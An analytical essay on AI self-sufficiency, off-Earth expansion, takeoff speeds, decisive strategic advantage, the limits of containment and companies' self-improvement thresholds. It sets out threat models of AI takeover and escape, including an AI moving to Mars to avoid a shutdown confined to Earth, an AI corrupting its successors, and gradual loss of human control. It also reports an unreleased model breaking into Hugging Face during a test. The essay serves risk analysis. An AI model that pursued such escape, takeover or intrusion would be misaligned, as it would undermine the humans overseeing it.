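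Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. An AI might need fewer and less skilled people if it told them what to do through earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands of people could eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would take far more.

In January 2026 Cotra thought AI could be self-sufficient within five years and probably would be within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent and expects it to take about 50. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack intelligence, which AI research could supply, whereas Lee is more concerned about their hands, durability and cost of repair. If Lee is right, a much more intelligent AI would still have to wait for better machines, unless it could design them quickly.

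### What a second planet adds

A second planet offers more materials and more room to collect energy. It would also protect an AI from a disaster or shutdown that affected only Earth.

An AI could move to another planet more easily than people could. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Sending it would take less than four days at 25 megabits a second, a rate NASA has achieved by laser over a typical distance between Earth and Mars. But somebody would first have to build a data centre and a power supply there.

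Surviving without human industry would be harder on Mars than on Earth. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between the planets, so an AI on Mars could not work closely with one on Earth. Sunlight on Mars is less than half as strong. Good launch opportunities from Earth come only about every 26 months, so a Martian factory might have to wait more than two years for a missing part that a factory on Earth could order from thousands of suppliers.

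A second site gives little protection unless it can make everything it needs. Suppose Earth and Mars each have an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster in a given year. If each site can survive alone, the chance of losing both in the same year is one in 10,000. If the Martian site needs chips from Earth, a disaster on Earth will eventually shut it down too, so the annual risk to the whole system is still about 1 per cent.

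Runaway growth could happen on Earth alone. Software can improve inside data centres, and the sunlight reaching Earth would allow about thirteen doublings of today's energy use. An AI would need other planets only to grow beyond that or to survive a disaster that affects the whole Earth. If it only needed a refuge, the sea floor or Antarctica would be much easier to supply than Mars.

### Taking Mercury apart

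*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the most optimistic case for growth beyond Earth. It proposes turning half of Mercury into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun to collect enough energy to launch probes to other galaxies. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the energy would lift material into space, where machines would make it into more collectors within five years.

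At Mercury's distance from the Sun, that first square kilometre would supply about 3 gigawatts at the assumed efficiency. A tenth of that power could lift 34 kg of material a second, or about 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material would make nearly 700 square kilometres of mirrors. The mirror area would grow almost 700-fold in each five-year cycle and reach the required size after about six cycles. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling the whole planet would take 31 years.

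The calculation assumes that machines can do any task that people can, including building more machines. At this scale, they must make the collectors entirely from local materials (full closure). If even 4 per cent of the collectors' mass came from elsewhere, the imports would weigh about 9 per cent as much as the Moon.

The size of the self-copying machine is just as uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a 30-gram device for the probes, because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne design that would take 500 years to copy itself. They admit it is much easier to show that such machines are compatible with physics than to say when, or whether, anyone could build them, though they expect the technology to become available over the next few thousand years. They also don't know how to cool Mercury's core while taking the planet apart.

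The finished swarm would also be hard to maintain. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), discussing the astronomer Brian Lacki's work, explains that collectors would need many different orbits to catch light going in every direction. Only a limited number of belts can fit round a star without crossing, and collectors in crossing orbits could collide at speeds comparable to their orbital speed, about 48 kilometres a second near Mercury's orbit. At that speed, a one-kilogram fragment would hit with the energy of more than a quarter of a tonne of TNT. Armstrong and Sandberg don't think this is a major difficulty, because the collectors would have plenty of energy to adjust their courses, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the swarm existed.

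## When growth could no longer be stopped or reversed

Growth on the scale of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would have to continue for decades without anyone stopping it. Growth is uncontrollable if no person, company or government, or group of them that could realistically act together, can halt or redirect it. It is irreversible if its effects remain after it halts. Neither property implies the other, and neither depends directly on speed.

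Fast growth can be stopped. In August 2026, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI could stop the work because it controlled the chips, but it did so only after the break-in. Nobody had been monitoring the model that broke in, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

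Slow growth can be unstoppable in practice. Carbon dioxide in the air rises by only about half a per cent a year, and any government could cut its own country's emissions. Governments have negotiated cuts since the early 1990s, but the level is still rising, partly because each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. AI companies have a similar problem. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute it needs. A rival without such monitoring could use that extra compute for research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore refuses to commit to its strictest recommendations alone, but it has promised to follow them when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

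If every company made that promise, all of them could stop together, but each would need a reliable way to check on the others. A joint halt becomes harder to arrange as the number of companies grows. If ten companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of joining a halt, the chance that all ten join is about 35 per cent.

Growth can also have permanent effects even if it stops. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can cancel the next model but can't recall the copies. Ord warns that a single AI with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it, so its influence might outlast it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Such a group could then halt AI research and remain in power.

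### How large a lead is decisive

Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder could be an AI, a company or a government. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it didn't try to rule the world with them. It may not have been able to, since it had only about ten in 1946 and the Soviet Union had an enormous army. So even a four-year lead in the most destructive weapon of the time was not clearly decisive.

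A lead in AI could be worth more if progress sped up. Suppose progress becomes ten times faster once an AI reaches a certain capability, and a rival reaches that capability six months after the leader. By then, the leader has made five years of ordinary progress. If the rival then speeds up equally, it stays six months behind, which is now equivalent to five years of ordinary progress.

The table also gives the lead in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The table uses an example from Anthropic in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from more chips and threefold from better algorithms. The last column assumes that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) normally rises by 14 points a year.

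| Pace of progress | Six-month lead, in ordinary progress | In effective compute | In ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 6 months | 3-fold | 7 |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 9-fold | 14 |
| Five times as fast | 2½ years | 243-fold | 35 |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | 59,000-fold | 70 |

For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. Ord concludes that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. The gap would keep widening if progress kept accelerating, but would narrow if the rival could copy the leader's methods or hire its staff.

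A lead in software doesn't immediately become a lead in factories or weapons. If two countries' robot industries both double every year, a six-month head start makes the leader's industry only 1.4 times as large as the other's. If they double every month, the same head start makes it 64 times as large. So a six-month lead would matter much more after physical production had sped up than at the start, when AI would still depend on human industry.

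No lead in months or ECI points is decisive by itself. A leader with 59,000 times as much effective compute might still have to negotiate with a nuclear-armed government that noticed the lead in time. A much smaller lead might be enough if nobody noticed it, or if those who did couldn't agree on a response.

### One leading project or many

Bostrom argued that the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, largely determines whether one project gets this far ahead. If takeoff lasts a few days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Takeoffs of months or years could lead to either outcome. Bostrom thought a project with a decisive advantage might well use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

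The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects more gradual change involving many more actors. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, so companies would spend heavily on it and use it widely. By the time the better system arrived, its owner would be competing against a world already transformed by AI that was nearly as good.

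Christiano defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent today. Governments would get a warning, but they would have to act on it while the world economy was growing faster than ever before.

The record up to late 2026 fits Christiano's account better. Companies have earned large revenues from a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and different companies' best public models are close in ability. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI equals about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. But public scores don't show how far apart the companies' unreleased models are. Past gradual progress also doesn't rule out a later jump. Fermi's reactor grew one layer at a time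 before it passed its threshold.

Having many actors makes it less likely that one will dominate, but also makes a halt harder to arrange. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might lose control without any single AI or company taking over. They would hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as higher profits or less reported crime. Each step would seem worthwhile, but eventually people would no longer understand the economy well enough to correct its course. So Christiano disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how people would lose control, and his objection gives little reason to think they would keep it.

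### Humans and chimpanzees

Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The same is true of the few hundred thousand chimpanzees in the wild, whose forests survive or disappear depending on what eight billion people do. By this argument, if an AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, people would have no more say in their future than chimpanzees have now.

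The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a large enough difference in ability can leave one species at the mercy of another without any hostility between them, but poor evidence about how large the difference has to be. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee, and for most of the roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed, they were no threat to chimpanzees as a species. They became one later, through farming, guns and chainsaws. So the comparison mixes a difference between individual minds with a much larger difference in what the two populations have learned.

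Chimpanzees also couldn't design humans, test early humans, choose what they learned or decide how many there would be. Developers can do all of these things with AI systems, at least at first, though those advantages would shrink if people came to rely on AI systems to design and test new ones.

Christiano also objects that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, not for science or engineering, so it is no surprise that they are useless at both. AI developers select for useful abilities, so they should get systems of every intermediate quality. If he is right, people would encounter many slightly superhuman systems before one that is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

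### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century are a better test of how small a decisive advantage can be, because people on both sides were equally intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, in 1511 with about 1,200 men.

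The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that these cases show how a small group with modest advantages can take over a much larger society. The Spaniards had steel swords, horses and ships, but not machine guns or aircraft. They also had experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean and knew more about their opponents than their opponents knew about them. Albuquerque's victories matter most to this argument because Asian ports had traded with the rest of the Old World for centuries and European diseases were not new there.

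Many historians give the conquistadors much less credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease and the divisions among the peoples they attacked. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. In the summer of that year, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed more than half of his Spanish soldiers. The survivors escaped to Tlaxcala, a rival state that could have killed them but took them in. In the final siege, about 900 Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war.

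The famous cases are also the successful ones. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same equipment as Cortés, and only four survived. Even the successes were less complete than they seem. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, and Albuquerque took ports but not the large inland empires.

The historians' account makes technology less important to the conquests, but it isn't reassuring. Cortés needed only a small advantage of his own because the Tlaxcalans hated the Aztecs and thought they could use him. They had good reasons for the alliance, but it still ended in three centuries of Spanish rule. Similarly, an AI that some companies or governments thought they could use against their rivals would need a smaller lead than one that faced everybody at once. How much smaller depends on how divided people are, which can't be measured by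 testing the AI.

### Whether any procedure could guarantee control

A theoretical argument seems to make the size of the lead irrelevant. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues use the theory of computation to argue that no procedure can guarantee control of an arbitrary superintelligent program. In general terms, it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a checker that can examine any program and always decide correctly whether running it would cause harm.
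2. Take any harmless program, Q, and write a new program that runs Q and does something harmful if Q ever finishes.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when Q finishes, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether Q finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program.
5. So the checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it is about checking every possible program, which an operator doesn't need to do. A checker can be right about many particular programs and answer "don't know" for the rest, which the operator can refuse to run. In 2009, for example, researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. Antivirus software is also useful, even though a similar theorem from the 1980s shows that no program can detect every computer virus without false alarms.

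The argument also doesn't depend on intelligence, since Q could be a few lines long. If it proved that people can't control a superintelligence, it would prove the same about a spreadsheet.

The practical difficulty is much more serious than the theoretical one. A large language model has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, nobody can define "harm" as exactly as seL4's specification defines the kernel's behavior, and nobody knows how to prove much about how such a model will behave. Better methods might solve these problems for a particular system, and the theorem does not rule that out.

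### The thresholds companies have set

Leading AI companies have decided when self-improvement becomes dangerous enough to require special measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The upper one, "Critical", is fully automated AI research. Anthropic's policy has one comparable threshold, which, like OpenAI's Critical threshold, can be met in either of two ways.

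| | Ability | Pace | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainable for several months | Halt development until safeguards meet a standard not yet specified |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected, plausibly because of AI | Stronger security, comprehensive records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and published risk reports |

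Neither company defines its threshold as a level of general intelligence. The ability tests cover only AI research, and the tests that have mattered so far measure the pace of that research.

Anthropic's pace test compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much. The increase must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that "double" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This makes the threshold much harder to reach. Claude Mythos Preview would already have met a productivity test, even if it gave engineers only half the productivity gain they reported.

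OpenAI's fivefold test is stricter still. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that the test would take effect only after seven months at five times the usual pace, or about three years' worth of progress. The post adds that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of models precisely and had no outside evaluators check GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. It proposes a halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months. Outsiders could check that more easily, but METR's horizons could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would make the halt about five months too early or too late. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building.

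Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the company's share prospectus. In the first, published in October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. In the third version, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on evidence from its current models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

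Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months before. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the line had not yet been crossed. No available measurement is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. In November Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, based on METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled.

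Treating the threshold as met based on expected acceleration gives an earlier warning than benchmark scores, which reflect research that has already taken place. But outsiders can't check that expectation, because Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Crossing either company's threshold doesn't mean that anyone has lost control. Anthropic remains free to pause, as it made explicit in its April clarification. But it warns in its prospectus that as AI does more of the research, parts of the process may become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. The pace of research is only an indirect sign of this difficulty, because a company could double its pace and still understand its models well, or lose track of what they were doing while progress was slow.

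On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for a different sort of limit, one on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Applying it would require a scale that measures both AI and people, and the ECI has no score for humans. A company doesn't need such a scale to compare its pace of research with its own past.
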